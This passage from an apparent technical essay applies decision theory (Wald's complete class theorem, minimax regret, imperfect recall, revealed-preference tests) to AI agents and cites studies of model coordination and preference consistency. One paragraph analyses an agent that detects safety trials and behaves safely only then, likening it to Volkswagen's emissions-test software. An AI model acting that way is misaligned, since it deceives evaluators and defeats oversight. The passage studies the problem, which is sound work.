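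Suppose AIXI's prior gives one environment eight times the weight of another because the first environment's shortest program is three bits shorter. A rival policy that does worse than AIXI only in the simpler environment, by 0.1, can do better by at most 0.8 in the more complex one. If the rival instead does worse only in the more complex environment, by 0.1, it can do better by at most 0.0125 in the simpler one.

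Whether a policy passes depends on the weights. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest weighted average value, so the standard is equivalent to Bayes optimality for the prior those weights define, as Leike shows. With equal weights on the six environments in the table, every policy has the same average, so all of them still pass. If we give slightly more weight to the environment in which right starts to earn a reward on day 2 after nothing earned one on day 1, "always left" fails. If the extra weight goes to its mirror image instead, the switching policy fails.

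Counting the environments in which a rival policy does better still involves choosing weights, because it gives every environment equal weight. Splitting one environment into two similar ones would double its influence.

Both problems also arise for AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which all policies tie if the agent has a finite lifetime. The agent has two possible actions, and each program in the prior begins with random bits that determine whether each action the agent takes is swapped for the other. Every sequence of actions is then equally likely to turn into any other, so the agent's choices make no difference. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI's high score depends on using the same prior to choose its actions and to grade them. If the grading prior gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other, AIXI scores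 at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

### Adding minimax regret

Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret requires no prior, and it usually leaves few policies even when dominance rules out none. If each of the two buttons pays on both days or never, the rule leads to a sensible policy of tossing a coin to choose the first button and switching the next day if it doesn't pay. The largest expected regret is half a payment.

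With all computable environments on the list, the advice becomes absurd. Suppose the agent presses buttons forever and each payment counts half as much as the one before, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Consider environments that pay for every press as long as all the presses so far match a secret sequence, and never pay again after the first mismatch. Someone who knows the sequence earns 1. For any policy, there is a sequence in which every press is one that the policy makes with probability one half at most. The policy's expected pay is then at most

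1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 1/3,

so its largest regret is at least 2/3. An agent that tosses a fair coin before every press does no worse than this in any environment. It follows at least the first n steps of the best plan with probability 1/2ⁿ, which keeps its regret to 2/3 or less. Any policy that favours one button while every press so far has paid has a larger worst-case regret. So after a hundred paid presses of the left button, minimax regret still requires the agent to toss a coin. To get better advice, the evaluator has to exclude the secret sequences, and that is again a judgement about which environments are plausible.

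Even with a short list of states, minimax regret requires a common scale for losses in different states, which dominance does not. In the original file-deletion example, the lowest possible risk is zero in both states, so regret equals risk. Minimax regret picks (ask, ask), with a regret of 5 in both states. If we multiply all the losses on harmful commands by ten, the same policies remain admissible, but the regret of (ask, ask) on harmful commands rises to 50. The rule now picks a mixture that follows (ask, stop) about 85% of the time and (stop, stop) otherwise, with a regret of about 8.5 in both states. An evaluator who uses minimax regret avoids estimating how common harmful commands are, but has to decide how much worse it is to lose a file than to delay someone's work.

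## Where learned agents break the theorem's assumptions

According to the finite complete class theorem, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The proof assumes that an agent can mix any two of its policies, and that the mixture's risk in each state is the average of theirs. It also leaves out the resources needed to find and run a policy. Learned agents often violate these assumptions. Even then, a dominated policy is a bad choice, and a policy that is optimal for a full-support prior can't be dominated. But an evaluator can't assume that every admissible policy is optimal for some prior.

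### Agents that cannot randomise

Operators often run language models at "temperature 0", a setting that always picks the most probable output. Suppose the file-deletion agent runs this way and can use only the nine pure policies, so the mixture that dominated (proceed, stop) is unavailable. Each of the other eight pure policies has a higher risk than (proceed, stop) in at least one state, so (proceed, stop) passes the admissibility test.

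Yet no prior makes it optimal. If a share h of commands is harmful, its average risk is 2 + 18h. This is lower than the 5 of (ask, ask) only if h is below 16.7%, and lower than the 0.5 + 23.5h of (proceed, ask) only if h is above 27.3%, so no value of h satisfies both conditions.

Minimax regret can justify the policy instead. If we multiply the losses on safe commands by ten, (proceed, stop) has a risk of 20 in both states, and every other pure policy has a risk above 20 in one of them, so (proceed, stop) is the minimax regret choice for those losses. The same rescaling works for any undominated policy that has some regret in every state. We rescale the losses in each state so that the policy's regrets are all equal. Any policy with a smaller maximum regret would then have to be better in every state, which is impossible because the first policy is undominated. Without mixtures, the weights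 that justify a policy may therefore be the scaling factors used with minimax regret rather than prior probabilities.

A deterministic agent can often imitate a random choice. It could use a fixed formula to scramble the text of each cleared command into a number, and check with a human whenever the number is divisible by three. In 1951 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one with the same risks, if there are finitely many states and actions and no single observation has positive probability. The formula has to stay secret, because someone who knows it can reword a harmful command until the agent runs it without asking.

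### Networks of a fixed size

A neural network that outputs probabilities can randomise, but it may be unable to produce the probabilities that a mixture of policies requires. Suppose each command has a risk score x from 0 to 10, and a very small network asks with probability σ(wx + b), where w and b are its weights and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With some weights, the network almost never asks below a score of 3 and almost always asks from 3 upwards. With others, it switches at 8 instead. An even mixture of these two policies asks half of the time at scores from 3 to 7, but almost never below 3. The network can't do this, because if its probability of asking is one half at two different scores, it is one half at every score.

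A larger network could produce the mixture, but it couldn't produce every mixture of its own policies. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the functions computed by networks of one fixed size never form a convex set, for any commonly used activation function. If they did, the set could contain at most as many linearly independent functions as the network has parameters, but shifting the inputs generates infinitely many. Their theorem is about functions, whereas Wald's needs a convex set of risk vectors. With few states, the risk vectors can form a convex set even if the functions don't.

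The small network can also fail to have any admissible version. Suppose commands with a score of 6 or more are harmful, the others are safe, and the loss is the probability of the wrong action. The S-curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so every network has some loss at every score. A steep enough curve centred on 5.5 has a lower loss at all eleven scores, so every network is dominated by another with larger weights, and none is admissible. The same thing happens in the problem where halving a number always lowers the loss.

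Both problems can be fixed. Petersen and colleagues show that networks with a limit on the size of their weights form a compact set, so a best network exists for any average of the losses. Computers already limit the size of weights. To mix two networks, an operator can store both and choose at random which one to run, which doubles the storage but not the computing time for each command.

### Agents without shared memory

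An AI service often handles each request in a separate call that keeps no memory of the others. If the agent tosses a coin in every call, its policy differs from a mixture that tosses one coin at the start and follows a fixed policy throughout.

The difference matters only when a loss depends on several calls together, and we have assumed that the file-deletion agent's losses add up across calls. But suppose the check wrongly clears two commands, each of which deletes one of the only two copies of a file. An agent that asks about cleared commands with probability 1/3 loses both copies with probability 2/3 if it tosses one coin for both commands, but only 4/9 if it tosses a separate coin for each.

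The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember having passed the first. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so a mixture that picks one of these plans in advance earns at most 1. But if the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

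4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25, and the best choice, p = 2/3, earns 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the driver's reasoning. A driver who can't randomise should plan to continue, but on reaching an exit thinks it equally likely to be either one, so exiting appears to be worth 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations, which do not conflict. One way to see this is to assume that a driver at an exit controls only the current decision. Under the best randomised plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the chance of being at the first is 0.6. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Wald's test avoids the issue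 because it compares complete plans.

The driver's problem applies to organisations too. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with the 1957 idea of treating many agents with the same interests as one forgetful decision maker. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to copies of an AI system that different people have deployed. For example, a company might want recommendation software on many phones to try out different content for a day without contacting its servers. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the company learns very little.

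*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes "forgetful" agents from "absent-minded" ones, which can't tell whether they have already made the decision in front of them. If the probabilities of everything outside the agent's control are known, only absent-minded agents can gain from randomizing at each decision. Telling the agent which call it is on is often enough to fix the problem. In the absent-minded driver problem, for example, a driver who can tell the exits apart gets home and earns the maximum payoff of 4.

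### Private coins and shared coins

Separate coin tosses can also be worse than a single shared one. Suppose an agent writes a report in two calls, one for each half, and the reader's software opens only format A or only format B. The agent doesn't know which, and the report is useless unless both halves are in the right format. If each call independently picks A with probability p, the report opens with probability p² if the software needs A and (1 − p)² if it needs B. Every value of p is undominated, because raising one of these probabilities lowers the other. But under any prior, their weighted average is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no value in between is optimal for any prior. With two separate fair coin tosses, the report opens a quarter of the time whichever format the software needs, compared with half the time with a shared toss.

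Neither kind of randomising can therefore replace the other in general. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) traces this fact to work by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1953. An operator can restore the theorem by giving all the calls a common random number and also letting each call toss its own coin. The achievable risk vectors then form a convex set again, and every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Because the set can have curved edges, the prior may have to give some states zero probability, as it did for the forecaster who always predicts 0.

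*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested what language models do when they need to choose differently from one another. In the final round, nine agents with identical prompts each submitted one job to either a server with room for six jobs or one with room for two. A coordinated plan would finish eight jobs. Agents that randomise independently with the same odds can finish at most 7.40 on average, by choosing the larger server about 74% of the time.

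When the agents knew that the larger server was working, none of the five models tested reached 7.40. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol always chose the larger server, so they finished six jobs and left the smaller server idle. The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for:

| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
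|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The agents spread out when they received different numbers, but when they all received the same number, nearly all of Sol's agents sometimes moved to the smaller server together. Haiku chose the larger server whatever number it received, so the repair works only if the model uses the randomness.

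### When others react to the policy

In matching pennies, an agent chooses heads or tails and loses 1 if its opponent guesses the choice. Suppose the opponent knows the agent's policy but not the result of any coin toss. Always choosing heads has a risk of 1, as does always choosing tails. An even mixture of the two has a risk of 1/2, but it would have a risk of 1 if risks averaged as Wald assumed. In general, choosing heads with probability p has a risk equal to the larger of p and 1 − p.

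This kind of reaction doesn't break the theorem. The separating hyperplane argument still works if a mixture's risk is *at most* the average risk of its policies in every state. This condition always holds against an opponent who wants the agent to lose, because the opponent has to choose one response to the whole mixture and can't tailor it to each policy.

The theorem can fail if others respond badly to randomness. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, B was worth 2 in both states. No prior supported it, and tossing a coin between A and C dominated it. Now suppose a client refuses to work with any agent that randomizes, so every mixture is worth 0. B is then undominated, but still no prior supports it.

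An evaluator can avoid this problem if the client reacts only to what the agent does. The state can then include the client's rule for responding to each sequence of actions, and the risk of a mixture is again the average of its components' risks. An opponent who guesses heads after seeing heads all week is reacting to actions. Reacting to the policy itself requires reading the agent's code or experimenting with copies of it, both of which are easier with software than with people.

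We can treat experiments with copies as extra calls to the same agent. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this approach for safety tests in simulated environments. Suppose a client tries out an agent once and rejects it if it runs a command without asking. The developer earns nothing from a rejected agent, 1 from an accepted agent that asks in real use, and 4 from an accepted agent that doesn't. If the agent can't distinguish the trial from real use, these are the absent-minded driver's payoffs, and the most profitable policy is to ask with probability 2/3. If the agent can recognise the trial, it can ask only then, which earns the developer 4. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

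Opponents that are also learning are harder to include in a list of states. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies AI agents that play the same game forever, update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule, and respond to strategies sampled from those beliefs. Under certain assumptions, their play eventually comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. One assumption is that each agent's prior gives some weight to how the others will actually play. Kang also excludes a class of games that includes matching pennies, because in those games learning to predict the opponent can be incompatible with responding optimally.

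### Undominated separately, dominated together

Even in a Nash equilibrium, all the agents can be worse off than they need to be. Suppose two agents share a computer, and each can submit either its urgent jobs or all its jobs. The first agent's delays, in hours, are:

| First agent submits | Other submits urgent jobs | Other submits all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent jobs | 1 | 4 |
| All jobs | 0 | 3 |

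The other agent faces the same choice. If we treat its behaviour as the state, submitting all jobs dominates submitting only urgent ones, so an agent passes Wald's test only if it always submits everything. But this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if both agents submit everything, each has a delay of 3 hours instead of 1.

In the server experiment, always choosing the larger server is undominated for a single agent, because if five or fewer of the others choose it, the job is certain to finish there, while the smaller server has more requests than it can finish. But when all nine agents always choose the larger server, each job has only a 67% chance of finishing, compared with 82% if each agent chose it 74% of the time. The policy is therefore jointly dominated, even though it is undominated for each agent separately.

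In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), teams in which each user had their own agent did worse than a single agent serving everyone. In one of the four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

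This is only partial evidence of joint dominance. The scores are totals for the group, so some users may have done better with an agent of their own. Many of the agents may also have followed policies that were poor even for their own user. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another environment, agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. Instructions that included insisting on a same-day visit raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Insisting on a visit also serves the agent's own patient, which suggests much of the failure did not come from a conflict between users.

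An organisation that controls all the agents can test them as one agent, with a separate loss for each user in each state. The theorem then gives weights for the users as well as the states. If the agents belong to rival companies, an evaluator can still show that their policies are jointly dominated, but no single company can adopt the better combination of policies on its own.

### Training data as a prior

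Developers train a model to have a low average loss over its training data, so the mix of situations in that data acts as a prior. Suppose 0.1% of the commands in the file-deletion agent's training data are harmful. A perfectly trained agent would then run every command, because (proceed, proceed) is the best policy when fewer than 0.65% of commands are harmful. If 3% of commands are harmful in actual use, this agent's average risk is 3, compared with about 1.2 for (proceed, ask). Wald's test can't detect the problem, because both policies are admissible.

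Training is also imperfect, and a model with a small average error can still make a large error in a rare situation. Suppose the average squared difference between a model's forecasts and the Bayes-optimal ones is 0.0001. In a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the training data, the model could forecast 0 where the Bayes-optimal forecast is 1. If a situation never appears in the training data, low average loss doesn't constrain how the model behaves there.

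The link to Bayesian prediction is most precise for *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, consider a model that learns from many prompts. Each prompt comes from a randomly chosen task and contains noisy examples of a function, and the model has to predict the function's next value. Under squared loss, the prediction with the lowest average risk is the average of the possible values given the examples, with the mix of training tasks as the prior. The risk of any model is then the sum of two parts:

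risk = average squared distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction + remaining uncertainty about the function.

Only the first part depends on the model. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for a simplified version of the Transformer (the network design behind most language models), this part shrinks with more training prompts and more examples in each. Under further assumptions, uncertainty about the task type falls exponentially toward zero as the prompt gets longer. They also trained a small standard Transformer on two types of task. Its errors closely followed those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and after a few examples they were close to those of a predictor given the task type in advance.

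These guarantees are averages over the training mix. If the inputs in use differ from those in training, the distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction can grow by at most an amount proportional to the shift, but the theorem assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. It therefore supports treating the training data as a prior but gives no reason to think that prior is a good one.

### Beliefs and actions that don't match

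Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent whose choices followed fixed odds. Simple statistical tools, trained to estimate those odds from the model's internal activity, were more accurate than the model's own answer when asked.

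In about 95% of games, the best reply to the estimated odds had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. Llama's own play achieved about 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and best replies to the estimates would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. The models also became worse at updating. By round 10, the correlation between the changes in their internal estimates and the changes Bayes' rule required had fallen to less than half its initial value.

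A rival that plays these best replies uses only information the model already has, so an evaluator could fairly include it in a dominance test. The results are averages over randomly generated games, so they don't show that the rival dominates the model, which would require it to do at least as well against every possible opponent.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared three smaller models' actions with their stated beliefs. The models played five games with hidden information, such as simple forms of poker, and after each action gave a probability distribution over what the opponent was hiding. On average, these distributions misplaced between 25% and 29% of the probability, measured against the correct distribution for an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. In the games where a model's actions responded to the situation, they were best replies to its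 stated beliefs between 4 percentage points less often and 19 points more often than chance, depending on the model. Kingston and colleagues asked for the action and the belief in separate calls, so a model may have acted on a belief other than the one it stated.

The models in both studies are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may have smaller gaps. But the results are another reason for evaluators not to substitute a model's stated probabilities for the prior its policy implies.

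### Better policies that cost too much

A policy can fail Wald's test because of a rival that nobody could realistically have found. Tewolde and colleagues report that finding the best policy for an agent with imperfect memory is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose payoff is within a fixed distance of the best. In their experiments, a leading commercial optimiser failed on all but tiny problems. Faster methods look for a policy that the agent can't improve by changing its action in a single call, but such a policy can still be far from the best. For example, a report whose two halves are written in separate calls might be worth 1 if both are in format A, 0.5 if both are in format B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B passes the check because changing one call would make the report worthless, even though changing both would double its value. A search like this can therefore prove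 that a policy is dominated if it finds one that dominates it, but finding none doesn't prove that the policy is undominated.

The obvious repair is to add a penalty for computation to the loss. Suppose a slower model examines the same commands more carefully and has risks of 1 on safe commands and 15 on harmful ones, so it dominates (proceed, stop). If running it adds 1.5 to the loss on each command, its risks become 2.5 and 16.5, and it no longer dominates (proceed, stop).

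The theorem still holds after this change if the cost arises each time a policy runs. A mixture that uses the slow model for one command in ten incurs, on average, a tenth of that model's running cost, so the mixture's risk is still a weighted average of the risks of its component policies. Fixed costs don't average this way, because a mixture of two systems incurs the full cost of building and maintaining both. Suppose any policy that randomises adds a fixed cost equal to a loss of 0.5 per command, perhaps because auditors require a record of every random choice. The best mixture improves on (proceed, stop) by only about 0.45 in both states, so (proceed, stop) is no longer dominated. It is still not optimal for any prior.

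If an evaluation also counts the effort of *finding* a better policy, a developer could defend almost any policy by claiming that the search would have taken too much effort. This may be a fair excuse for having used the policy in the past, but it is no reason to keep using it once an evaluator has found a better one.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, instead penalize a rule for using information. They subtract from its expected utility a penalty proportional to the *mutual information* between the agent's information and its report, which measures how strongly the report depends on that information. The best rules then have a Gibbs form, in which the probability of each report is its overall frequency multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility in the situation at hand. Polson and Zantedeschi state that, among the rules they consider,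 these form an essentially complete class if we prefer higher expected utility and lower mutual information.

This version allows mixtures, because a mixture of two rules never uses more information than the two rules use on average. But it fixes a prior from the start, whereas Wald's theorem derives one. Mutual information is also a poor measure of computing time. Copying a very long number and listing its prime factors both reveal exactly which number it is, so both outputs have the same mutual information with the number, but finding the factors can take far more computing.

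## Testing whether language models' choices fit any utility function

An evaluator without the losses that Wald's test requires can still ask an AI system many questions and check whether its answers are consistent with each other. The aim, as in Rambachan's test of judges, is to find out whether any utility function could explain the choices, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers.

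*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three such tests for language models. Each relies on a *representation theorem*, which states that choices meet certain conditions if and only if some probability distribution, some utility function, or some pair of the two would produce them. The evaluator makes up betting or shopping problems, collects the model's choices, and computes how far they are from meeting the conditions.

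### Bets against stated probabilities

Suppose a model gives a command a 10% chance of being harmful, a 20% chance of being flagged, and a 35% chance of being harmful, flagged or both. Each number is plausible on its own, but the third can't be more than 30%, the sum of the first two.

If the model is willing to bet at these odds, an opponent can guarantee a profit of at least 5 cents. The opponent buys two tickets from the model, one for 10 cents that pays $1 if the command is harmful and one for 20 cents that pays $1 if it is flagged. The opponent also sells the model, for 35 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if either or both happen. These trades leave the opponent 5 cents ahead. If neither event happens, no ticket pays. If exactly one happens, the opponent collects $1 and pays $1. If both happen, the opponent collects $2 and pays $1.

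A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated probabilities. A linear programme can find the best one. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the opponent's stake on it, which is negative for tickets the opponent sells. The programme chooses the stakes to

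maximise the smallest value, over all states, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Eᵢ − pᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where Eᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 otherwise. In the example, the best stakes are one third of a dollar on each ticket, for a guaranteed profit of about 1.7 cents. If the stated probabilities are coherent, the maximum is zero.

The incoherent forecasts also fail Wald's test when loss is the sum of squared errors. Changing them to 11.7%, 21.7% and 33.3% lowers this loss by about 0.034 if both events happen and by about 0.0008 otherwise, so the new forecasts dominate the old ones. A set of forecasts can be improved in this way if and only if it is incoherent.

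Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts of related events were consistent. They found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reasoned at length before answering. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so the check can give some indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

### Choices from two budgets

The second test concerns spending. Suppose a model has $200 a week to spend on hours of human review and hours of computing, and it makes these purchases:

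| | Price of review | Price of computing | Hours of review | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $20 | $10 | 9 | 2 |
| Week 2 | $10 | $20 | 4 | 8 |

In week 1, the week 2 purchase would have cost 4 × $20 + 8 × $10 = $160, leaving the model $40 to buy more of both goods. A utility function that explains its choice must therefore rank the week 1 purchase higher. But in week 2, the week 1 purchase would have cost 9 × $10 + 2 × $20 = $130, so by the same reasoning the function must rank the week 2 purchase higher. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain both choices.

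The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those across longer chains of choices. One purchase is revealed to be at least as good as another if the model chose it when it could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices connects them. GARP requires that the first purchase cost at least the whole budget the model had when it chose the second. The economist Sydney Afriat's theorem states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them.

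Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the violations are. We count a choice as evidence of a preference only if the alternative would have cost at most a share e of the budget, and look for the largest e that avoids contradictions. In the example, the alternatives cost 80% and 65% of the budget. The contradiction needs both comparisons, so it disappears once e is below 0.8, which is the index. A model that satisfies GARP has an index of 1.

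Another measure is how much money the inconsistency wastes. Buying the two bundles in the opposite weeks would provide the same total hours for $290 instead of $400, saving 27.5%. This measure is positive whenever choices violate GARP, whereas Afriat's index can still equal 1 if some alternative costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

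Yiting Chen and colleagues applied the GARP test to GPT-3.5 in 2023. According to Andrews, the model divided budgets in problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in each kind of problem, higher than people's in comparable experiments. This is impressive for such an old model, but the test had only two goods per problem and relatively few budgets. More of either would create more opportunities for contradiction.

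### A prior and a utility function together

A model can have coherent probabilities and consistent tastes but fail to combine them. The third test, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one prior and one concave utility function can explain a set of investments.

Suppose a model buys tickets that each pay $1 in one kind of weather:

| | Price of rain ticket | Price of sun ticket | Budget | Rain tickets | Sun tickets |
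|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 cents | 40 cents | $100 | 120 | 70 |
| Round 2 | 40 cents | 60 cents | $200 | 170 | 220 |

These choices satisfy GARP. The model bought more of both tickets in round 2, and that purchase would have cost $190 in round 1, when the budget was $100.

But they fail the Echenique–Saito test, because no single probability of rain fits both rounds. With a concave utility function, having more money never makes an extra dollar more valuable. In round 1, the model chose to have more money in rain than in sun, although rain tickets cost 1.5 times as much. This fits a concave utility function only if the model's probability of rain is at least 60%, which makes rain at least 1.5 times as likely as sun. In round 2, it chose to have more money in sun, although sun tickets cost 1.5 times as much, which requires a probability of rain of at most 40%.

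A linear programme can carry out the general test, which looks for such contradictions across any number of choices and states. To measure how serious a violation is, Andrews multiplies the larger payment in each comparison by a fraction e and finds the largest e that removes the contradiction. In this example, e is 170/220 ≈ 0.77.

The two rounds would pass a more lenient version of the test that lets the value of money depend on the state. Someone who needs about $120 for repairs if it rains might sensibly make both purchases. Andrews found no published study that ran either version on a language model.

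### How these tests differ from Wald's

Like the complete class theorems, these theorems show that passing a test guarantees that a suitable prior or utility function exists. The proofs are similar too. A linear programme finds either a dominating mixture or a supporting prior for a policy, and either a Dutch book or a fitting distribution for stated probabilities.

The main difference is that Wald's test requires the evaluator to supply the losses and the chances of each observation, while the tests in this section compare a model's choices only with each other.

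For example, the file-deletion agent's backwards policy (stop, proceed) fails Wald's test but would pass a consistency test, because it makes sense for an agent that believes the check's results are reversed.

Andrews points out that a model that passes one of these tests can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. But the model's answers to new questions may reveal a contradiction, and a weak set of questions reveals very little. If the second budget is always large enough to buy more of everything, as in the weather example, two purchases may be unable to violate GARP.

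### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 18 open and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models repeatedly which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the answers to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to the other.

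They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to fit the answers as well as possible. The fitted probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

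This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples would contain a cycle. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

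In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. If a model prefers protecting a forest to owning a painting, it should also prefer protecting a larger forest to owning that painting. They turned outcomes from the earlier study into "ladders" of seven steps, each better than the last. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new steps, and 100 ladders passed checks by people and another model, GPT-5.5.

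Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. For a given ladder and statement, a model passed if it never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. They ran this test on 16 configurations of models:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
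| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all configurations was 59.5%. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. So the models could usually tell which step was better, but often didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing the steps with something else. The largest model in the GPT-5.4 family was not the most consistent. Reasoning helped all three members of that family but not GLM-4.5.

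A model fails the ladder test if its choices dip even once, such as from 10 out of 20 to 9, but it passes if it always chooses the unrelated statement, since its choices never go down. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score partly because its choices hardly changed from step to step. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Choices that hardly change may be reasonable, because even the worst version of one outcome can be better than another outcome, but the model with the highest score does not necessarily have the most consistent values.

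The two studies are compatible. Three outcomes drawn from a varied list of 500 will often be far apart in value, which makes cycles unlikely, whereas neighbouring steps of a ladder are close in value. A utility function can therefore summarise a model's broad preferences well and still predict the wrong answer when two options are nearly equal. However, Ajayi and colleagues undermine the idea that models become consistent simply by getting larger.

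### Testing the axioms of expected utility

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four conditions that together imply that an agent maximises expected utility:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The model makes the same choice when the options change places |
| Transitivity | Its choices among three options contain no cycle |
| Continuity | As the chance of a good prize rises from 0% to 100%, it switches from a sure amount to the gamble only once |
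| Independence | Its preference between two gambles stays the same after both are mixed with the same third gamble |

Models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often than models that did not. Telling a model to act afraid, angry, sad or joyful made it slightly less consistent.

In the tests of continuity and independence, however, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise the money they gained. A model could pass by calculating averages correctly, whatever it would have preferred without that instruction. Reasoning helps with arithmetic, so these two tests provide weaker evidence that reasoning makes a model's own preferences more consistent. The other tests did not always specify a goal.

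Tak and colleagues also offered one reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. It strongly favoured the known chance. That choice alone is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the model may think the unknown bet has less than a 50% chance of winning. But suppose the unknown bet depends on which of two colours a ball is, and the model prefers the known bet whichever colour wins. It would then have to think each colour is less than 50% likely, which no prior allows because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

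Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to be wary of unknown odds. Weaker axioms permit this by letting an agent keep a set of priors and judge each action by the prior under which it does worst. Someone who adopts those axioms would accept choices that the Echenique–Saito test rejects.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) studied how closely models' choices follow average payoffs. Nine models chose repeatedly between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on 94.3% to 99.9% of trials when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it was lower. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 83.5% and 10.8%.

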